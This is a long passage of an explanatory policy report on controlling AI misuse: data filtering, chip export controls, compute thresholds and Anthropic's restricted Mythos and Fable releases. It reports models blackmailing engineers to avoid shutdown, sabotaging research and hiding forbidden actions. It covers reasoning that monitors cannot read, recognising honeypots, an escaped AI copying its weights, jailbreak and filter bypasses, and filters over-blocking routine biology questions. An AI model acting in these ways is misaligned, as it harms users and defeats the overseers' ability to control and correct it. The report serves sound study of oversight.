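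Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training a single model instead of several with different data filters. Their method, GRAM, steers hazardous knowledge into separate modules during training, and the developer can switch each module on or off. In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one GRAM model roughly matched several models that were each trained on differently filtered data. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, has not applied the method to its production models.

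Both schemes make filtering more practical by turning it into a kind of tiered access, but they give up some of its protection. A dishonest employee with the right authority, or a thief who stole the complete model, could switch a module on. Neither could get the hazardous material from a model that never learned it, at least until they retrained the model.

### Why open-weight models gain the most

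The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Most other misuse controls then stop working. The user can leave out the misuse filter, and the developer cannot see conversations, close an account or recall the copies. Brief retraining removes the model's refusals. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the experiments, explains that suppressing knowledge is plausible only when people use the model through an interface its developer monitors.

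An open-weight model trained on filtered data at least starts without the hazardous knowledge, and anyone who wants to add it must find the right data and pay for the training. This is a considerable barrier for a small group without specialists, though only a modest one for a government. Filtering also matters more as open models improve. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put their usual lag behind closed models at six to twelve months, so dangerous abilities that first appear in closed models may soon be available in models anyone can download.

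For closed models, removing hazardous training data is more of a second line of defence. The company can already refuse requests, monitor use and cut off customers, but removing the data helps if someone gets past the misuse filter or steals the weights.

Filtering works only if other developers do it too. Someone looking for help with a pathogen will choose the most knowledgeable model available, and a single capable open model trained on unfiltered data would provide that help. There is little sign that filtering is common practice. In a discussion beneath *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where the study's lead author summarised the results, one participant said they had seen little from open-model developers about filtering.

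### When the model can look the answer up

Filtering hazardous material out of training data is a weaker limit if the model can be given the missing information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, much like the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking interfered with the models' use of the supplied text, so combining it with filtering gave better protection. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

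Take a harmless fact as an example. Venus will next pass directly between the Earth and the Sun in December 2117. If a developer deletes every document that gives this date from the training data, the finished model cannot recall it, but it can still answer correctly when a user pastes in a page from an astronomy website. An agent with a search tool can find the page itself.

Even without internet access, a capable model might work out the date of the next transit of Venus. The orbits of Earth and Venus are well known, and a model that has learned orbital mechanics can write a short program to calculate the date. Johannes Kepler predicted the 1631 transit from planetary tables, with much less information. To prevent the calculation, the developer would also have to remove orbital mechanics from the training data, and perhaps some of the mathematics behind it, which would make the model useless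 to astronomers.

Other facts are much harder to work out. The metal gallium melts at about 30°C, but this is difficult to calculate from physical theory, so a model without the number would need a reference book or a laboratory. Some hazardous knowledge similarly consists of experimental results that are hard to predict. Filtering should remain effective longest for this kind of fact, provided the model cannot search for it. However, a system able to direct laboratory work could repeat some of the original experiments.

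A reader on the forum LessWrong asked, in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, whether switching off a GRAM module would help if the model could derive the missing knowledge again. The experiments with small models cannot settle this, because those models were poor at reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues also argue in filtering's favour that if the information can be found by searching, a person could find it too, so the model offers limited extra help. This argument is most convincing for single facts. A capable agent could do much more for a beginner than a search engine does, such as reading hundreds of papers, reconciling their methods and explaining an unexpected result.

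Another argument for filtering is that it makes a model easier to monitor. Rathi and Radford expect a model to reason at length about a subject missing from its training data, which gives a monitor more text to inspect. But this advantage may be shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a statement from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would then miss some of the model's reasoning.

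Blocking an agent's access to particular databases, or to the internet as a whole, would make a filtered model take longer to acquire the hazardous knowledge left out of its training data. Companies can do this for closed models, and could open a specialised database only to trusted users. Whoever runs an open-weight model, however, decides what it can access.

### Can filtering limit autonomy?

Filtering suits narrow knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. It is poorly suited to the skills that let an agent work alone. An agent that repairs software overnight, for example, has to divide the job into steps, write code, read error messages and try something else when a repair fails. It learned these skills from code repositories, manuals, forum discussions and a great deal of ordinary prose. A keyword list could not pick out the material that teaches planning, and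 removing all programming material would leave the developer with a model it could not sell.

The same skills would help an agent that had escaped its operators. Copying itself to another server, for example, requires ordinary knowledge of networks and operating systems, which any agent that maintains servers must have. Removing pathogen research from the training data would make such an agent less dangerous in one respect but would not reduce its ability to act independently.

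A narrower filter might make an agent easier to supervise. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor their models, including material on honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. A model trained without this text might find honeypots harder to recognise, so tests would reveal more about its real tendencies. The researchers expect their results to extend to this kind of material but have not tested this.

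The drawbacks are the same as before. An agent with a search tool can read about honeypots, and a capable one might guess that its operators would set traps. A company that uses its models for safety research would also lose a useful assistant. An agent that doesn't know how its operators monitor it can still delete a database if it has permission.

### Choosing data to shape conduct

Developers can also use training data to influence how a model tends to use its abilities, but simply removing bad examples has worked poorly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones, even with safety training. They suspect that removing documents does not prevent tendencies such as rudeness or compliance because these do not depend on precise knowledge. A model may also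 need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

Adding good examples to the training data looks more promising. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research round-up, summarises an experiment in which ordinary discussion of AI in the training data increased misaligned behaviour, while adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45% to 9%.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, mostly with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests, the model was already known to sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They concluded that its safety training, mostly ordinary chats, had not prepared it to act through software tools. In unfamiliar situations, it seemed to fall back on expectations from its original training text, including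 science fiction about dangerous machines.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%.

Another training set consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice but took no action itself. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the more direct training. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

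The direct training lowered the score on the test it resembled but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

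Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalises much better than the rest. But a developer can test how well training generalises only in situations it has thought of, and a more capable agent will meet many others.

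Training data chosen to shape a model's behavior also does not change its abilities or permissions. A well-trained agent may ask before it transfers money, but if its software allows the transfer without approval, the only safeguard is the agent's inclination to ask. Someone with an open-weight copy could train that inclination away with less effort than it would take to restore knowledge missing from the training data.

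## Chip export controls and computing-power thresholds

Retraining an open-weight model, training a new model and running a finished one all require specialised chips. A government that restricts the supply of chips therefore restricts all three, whatever the people or the AI system involved intend. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips mainly to stop China from using them for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. The European Union and California instead place extra legal duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation.

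### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm almost for free, but a supplier can withhold a chip because it can be in only one place. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Large collections of chips are hard to hide because they need big buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a town.

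Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features.

A chip shortage limits what a developer can build. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a standard unit, can do about 10^15 of these per second, though a training run might achieve only 40% of that. At this rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 90 days on about 32,000 H100s. A developer with only 1,000 would need almost eight years.

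A limit on chips applies equally to a criminal, a general and an AI system trying to train its own successor. It is also much less selective than data filtering, since it holds back cancer research as much as weapons research. It does little about models that already exist, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, said in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was outside its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre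 in Malaysia could therefore sell a Chinese developer access to chips that nobody could lawfully ship to that developer.

A rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has narrowed this gap since 19 November 2026. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

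Suppose a Malaysian data centre orders Nvidia servers to rent to a Chinese AI company. A supplier that knows about the plan now needs a licence to ship the servers if the centre will provide such customers with more than a set amount of computing power. If the centre buys the servers to rent to local banks and later switches to the Chinese company, the centre itself may need the licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Officials decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping and social media sites are exempt.

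The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that data centres networked to work as a single unit count together. Even so, 760 H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed could do almost 10^25 FLOP of training. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent a useful amount of computing power without anyone needing a licence for remote access.

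The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Suppliers seem to have reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. But it also notes that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

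The rule does not control the models trained on the chips. It formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 but the government never enforced.

American policy on selling chips directly to China has moved the other way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse certain exports to China with case-by-case review. This opened the way for Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen remote users. The think tank behind the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the change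 could permit exports of up to a million chips. By November, only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China, according to an estimate by Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

### The expected effect on Moonshot

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually has a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule is milder than the complete cutoff in Moonshot's forecast because it allows licences and leaves smaller rentals alone. If the forecast is right, the controls would slow Moonshot considerably but wouldn't stop it at any particular level of capability.

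A delay could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Moonshot has published the weights of its Kimi models, so delaying a release also gives everyone else more time before they face a stronger open-weight model.

Developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by distillation, training a model on answers from a more capable one. This lets them benefit from computing power that someone else paid for. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder, and The Business Times' sources partly blame those safeguards for the delay of GLM-5.5, a model from Moonshot's rival Z.AI. The new chip rule could push its release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times larger. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such efficiency gains.

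Chinese factories cannot soon replace the chips that export controls block. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But smugglers have supplied China with far more capacity than that.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

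*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most careful public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch put the likely range at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of that computing power.

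Customs records provide a separate check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures rarely match and some servers contain no AI chips. Nanos and colleagues find similar gaps in other trade data. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That much power would run about a million H100s, if each needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Their firm sells the data behind this estimate, and much of it is private.

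The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows how hard it is to count chips once they are sold. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies smuggling and that Huang, Nvidia's CEO, told the Senate the company had found no proof of it, but that the Justice Department is investigating.

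Export controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but a determined buyer with enough money can still get them. Smuggling is a smaller problem for a rule meant to slow a whole country than for one meant to stop every dangerous project. If a third of a country's chips are missing from the official record, controls can still slow the country down, but a ban on a particular training run could fail completely.

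### Thresholds in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Unless it successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

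California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report for each new model they release. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally.

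Neither threshold caps the computing power a company may use. A company may train a model with ten times the Californian amount, though it has more paperwork and tests to do. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it would do so because of the model's risks or the company's failure to comply. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

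Actual caps appear only in proposals, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and monitor those above 10^22.

| Measure | Threshold | What happens above it |
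|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | About 760 H100s serving covered companies | Supplier or data centre needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training | Developer must notify, test, reduce risks and report |
| California's act | 10^26 FLOP of training | Developer must publish and report |
| Draft treaty (not in force) | 10^24 FLOP of training | Training is forbidden |

Reporting duties can still help prevent a catastrophe. A government that knows which companies are training the largest models knows whom to call in an emergency, and whose training to stop if it later decides on a cap. Reports about internal use are especially relevant to loss of control, because a dangerous system could escape before its developer releases it. But reporting doesn't make a model less capable or require an official to approve what the model does.

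### How a fixed threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a result that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. That would move it from above California's threshold to below even the lower European one. The number of H100s needed to train it in 90 days would fall from 32,000 to about 1,200.

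Measured rates are uncertain but close to the one in this illustration. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 4.4 × 10^24 in three years. The paper's plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a result between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25.

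*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares newer models on a common scale and gives somewhat higher estimates of how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same model would need only 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, which 150 H100s could supply in 90 days. That is well below the American threshold for remote access.

These averages may exaggerate what small groups can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. A group with 100 chips may gain little from a new design that fully benefits a company with 30,000.

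Efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips, so controls can preserve those companies' lead even as they fail to keep an ability out of others' reach. That failure matters if the danger lies in a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen. The first developer to reach that skill may need an enormous data centre, but a few years later a much smaller one may be enough. The number of chips is also growing, and the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

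Legislators can lower a threshold to keep up. The European Commission can amend its figure without a new act of parliament, and a Californian agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. But each reduction covers more developers, and many of their models will be harmless. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model in 2029 might also cover hundreds of translation tools and customer-service bots.

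### Computing power used while a model runs

A training threshold also doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that developers could often reach the same performance with about a tenth of the training computation by using 10 to 100 times as much computation on each answer.

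In the earlier example, this would reduce the training compute needed after three years from 3.7 × 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would fall well below both the European and Californian thresholds. Its owner would pay much more per answer, which might be acceptable for a few hard problems, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, but not for serving millions of customers.

Chip controls have an advantage over training thresholds because they also restrict running a model. Someone who steals a model's weights needs no training compute, but still needs chips to run the model, and many more to run a large team of agents around the clock. A chip shortage can therefore limit the scale of an attack even when it is too late to limit training.

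### Using chip tracking for a halt or a shutdown

Some researchers want governments to track chips so that they could stop dangerous AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide. They want countries to build it before they agree that a halt is necessary, because a government that waits for an emergency will not know where the chips are. Todd (2026) also argues that tracking chips would help authorities shut down an AI system that had escaped its operators.

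A halt would start with a register of advanced chips, compiled from the records of the few factories that make them. Owners would report when they sold or moved chips. Inspectors would visit large data centres to check that no one was running a forbidden training job. If someone was, the authorities could cut the power or remove the chips.

Chips can also help confirm their own location. A trusted server sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip registered in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds. This method exposes a chip that has been moved, unless a smuggler extracts its secret code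 and uses it to answer from the original location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check.

If an AI system copied its own weights to an unknown server, the register would help investigators decide where to look. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4, takes up about 750 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs at least 10 of them. Investigators could therefore ignore almost every ordinary computer and ask the operators of registered chips to check for work that no customer had ordered. The operators could then switch off the affected machines, which would stop the copy running on them whether a thief, an official or the AI itself had made it.

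But 10 chips fit in two servers, far below the American threshold of about 760 and even below the draft treaty's, which covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chip tracking is therefore better suited to limiting the growth of an escaped system than to finding its last copy. It would find a system running thousands of copies much sooner than one running only a few. Investigators would also have to find every copy, in every country, faster than the system could make new ones. Tracking would miss the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, though large groups of them would still show up in electricity use.

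Shutting down chips remotely would be faster than sending inspectors, but it would give attackers a new target. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that such a feature would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose it, since foreign customers might not buy chips that Washington could turn off. The security concern is still serious, particularly if capable AI systems could be among the attackers. Cutting the electricity to a registered data centre would avoid this risk, but would also stop the work of everyone else there.

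### Domestic leaders, racing and concentrated power

Today's export rules restrain companies that trail the leading AI developers. The most capable models come from American developers, which can buy as many chips as they can afford. Feith cites estimates that the US will produce about 6.9 million units of Nvidia's B300, a much faster chip than the H100, in 2026. If a system capable of escaping human control is built, the first will probably be in an American data centre, which the export rules were never meant to restrict. Changing this would require a domestic cap, which neither European nor Californian law contains.

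Export controls may also make a race more intense. The Senate hearing at which Huang testified was called "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), and a policy with that aim gives the leading country a reason to hurry. It also gives China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually end American influence over the chip supply. A chip-based halt would need Chinese and American inspectors to trust each other's records, and years of sanctions and smuggling make that trust harder to build.

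Supporters reply that a larger lead lets American companies slow down for safety without being overtaken. If Moonshot's releases come six months later than planned, its American rivals gain some time. But the rule doesn't require them to use it for safety, and they would still be competing with each other. The argument would be much stronger if the government tied the controls to a limit at home.

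The administrative work behind the rule might be more useful than the rule itself. Suppliers now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, data centres have to add up the computing power they rent to certain companies, and exporters have to report some shipments. A government that wanted to enforce a halt would need the same kind of information about everyone, including American companies.

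It would also hold a great deal of power, because controlling which companies may have chips means controlling who can build advanced AI. A government able to switch off data centres could use that ability against a newspaper or an opposition party. Some critics of restriction would rather make society more resilient to attacks. Supporters of a halt could reduce the danger of abuse by giving several countries a veto over any decision to restart forbidden training, and by requiring a court order before anyone shuts down an ordinary data centre. But an escaped system might be able to copy itself many times while judges deliberated, so the law would need an emergency exception, which would be the easiest part for a government to abuse.

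## Restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In 2026 Anthropic took three approaches to controlling who could use its models' dangerous abilities. In April it gave a model with exceptional hacking skills only to selected organisations. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with filters that send risky requests to a weaker model. By the end of November it had paused the release of new frontier models until its filters improved.

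### The releases and the pause

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, which let a limited group use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The IAPS policy briefing *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the group as a few major technology companies.

On 9 June the company launched two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. When a filter triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Claude Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing members, is the same model without the cybersecurity filters, according to Anthropic.

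Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It complied anyway, then trained a filter against the Amazon technique. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

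Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the release pause on 30 November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the misuse filters had not reached the standard needed for more capable models. The pause applies to new models, so customers can keep using those already on sale.

### How far Mythos exceeded the trend

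Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a simulated network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

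The evidence is weaker for skill at finding unknown flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

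### How a misuse filter decides

The requests a misuse filter screens are often ambiguous, because the same work can help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

The company has to choose how strict the filter should be. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter misses 1% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch 99 dangerous requests but also flag about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 200 would be dangerous. A stricter setting might catch the last dangerous request, but would block thousands more harmless ones.

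Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only material within that margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies the Amazon technique as this kind of bypass.

Anthropic and outside testers have published several measurements of Fable 5's filters:

| Measurement | Result |
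|---|---|
| Sessions in which a filter triggered, at launch | Under 5% |
| Harmful one-message hacking requests that the model answered, with or without 30 known jailbreaks | None |
| Attempts with the Amazon technique that the new filter blocks | Over 99% |
| Change in biology reroutes after an August update | Down about 85% |
| Rerouting on ProgramBench, an independent benchmark | 100% |

None of these figures measures the share of dangerous requests that get through in ordinary use, which Anthropic could estimate only by finding requests its filters had missed. The 5% figure also includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

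In Fable 5's first days, its filters mistakenly rerouted routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer, according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because perfecting the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Even after the August update, Fable 5 still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work.

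Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an older GovAI post. They prefer limiting the damage from misuse or punishing it afterwards, because both hinder fewer legitimate users, but they accept blunt restrictions where the possible harm is severe enough. Biological weapons clearly meet that condition, but a question about mitochondria doesn't, and a filter that blocks many such questions also gives users a reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

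Filters can also interfere with other safety work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it was hard to tell whether Fable 5 or its weaker substitute was answering. In July, filters blocked some of the people investigating the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Repeated attempts and stored conversations

Fable 5's filters have held up well against deliberate attack. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external competition produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

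An attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 400 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a good filter will reject most variations of a harmful request, but the company still needs to notice who keeps trying and close their accounts.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' conversations. It says that it will not train models on the data, that it logs every time a person looks at the data, and that it deletes nearly all of it after the 30 days. Keeping these records conflicts with data minimization, but they can help catch an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces.

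### Tiered access and customer checks

Tiered access lets the company treat a hospital's security team differently from a ransomware gang even when both type the same words, which a filter can't do. To identify them, the company needs know-your-customer checks.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has three levels. An ordinary GPT-5.5 user who asks for code to exploit a known flaw may get a warning and a link to apply for verification, as in an example from OpenAI. A verified user gets fewer refusals. A smaller group of approved partners can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* calls the company's most permissive model for security work. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5.5 Cuts Refusals for Verified Cyber Workflows* recounts a demonstration in which a request to test an exploit produced only a defensive check at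 the verified level, while GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the attack against a live target.

Verifying users offers little protection if a criminal can steal a verified person's password. OpenAI therefore requires individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security, while organisations can instead attest that their staff log in through a phishing-resistant system, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

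Anthropic sets access by subject as well as by how much it trusts the user. Glasswing members get Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, while biologists can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for looser biology filters. Separating access by subject limits the damage from a mistaken approval. At launch, Anthropic planned to keep the cybersecurity filters on for approved biologists, so a biologist with bad intentions would not also get unfiltered help with hacking.

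The government's order behind the June shutdown concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to cut off hundreds of millions of people because it had no reliable way to verify nationality on the spot. If it had checked passports in advance, it could have kept the service running for Americans, but it would also have built a large store of identity documents. A government could use such a system to decide who gets advanced AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

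Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy proposal from December, calls for governments to expand customer checks to several points in the supply chain. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would have to find out who their customers are and who ultimately controls them. So would companies that give users elevated access to high-risk abilities. Both would also watch for later signs that a customer had lost control of the account or was misusing it.

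OpenAI checks people who want more permissive access to its models, but someone it rejects can try another company. Microsoft wants a common international baseline for such checks, which would make that harder. Its proposal also covers customers who never ask for a permissive model but rent enough chips to train or run one. This could obstruct an escaped AI system trying to rent a large data centre, since it would need a convincing identity or a human accomplice. It would not stop the system from renting the ten or so chips that a single copy might need, because Microsoft's checks on computing power are for "frontier-scale" customers.

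### One dangerous request from four sources

Someone might ask a model to find an unknown flaw in a program that companies use to log in to their servers, and to write code that breaks in through it. The checks on that request depend on where it comes from.

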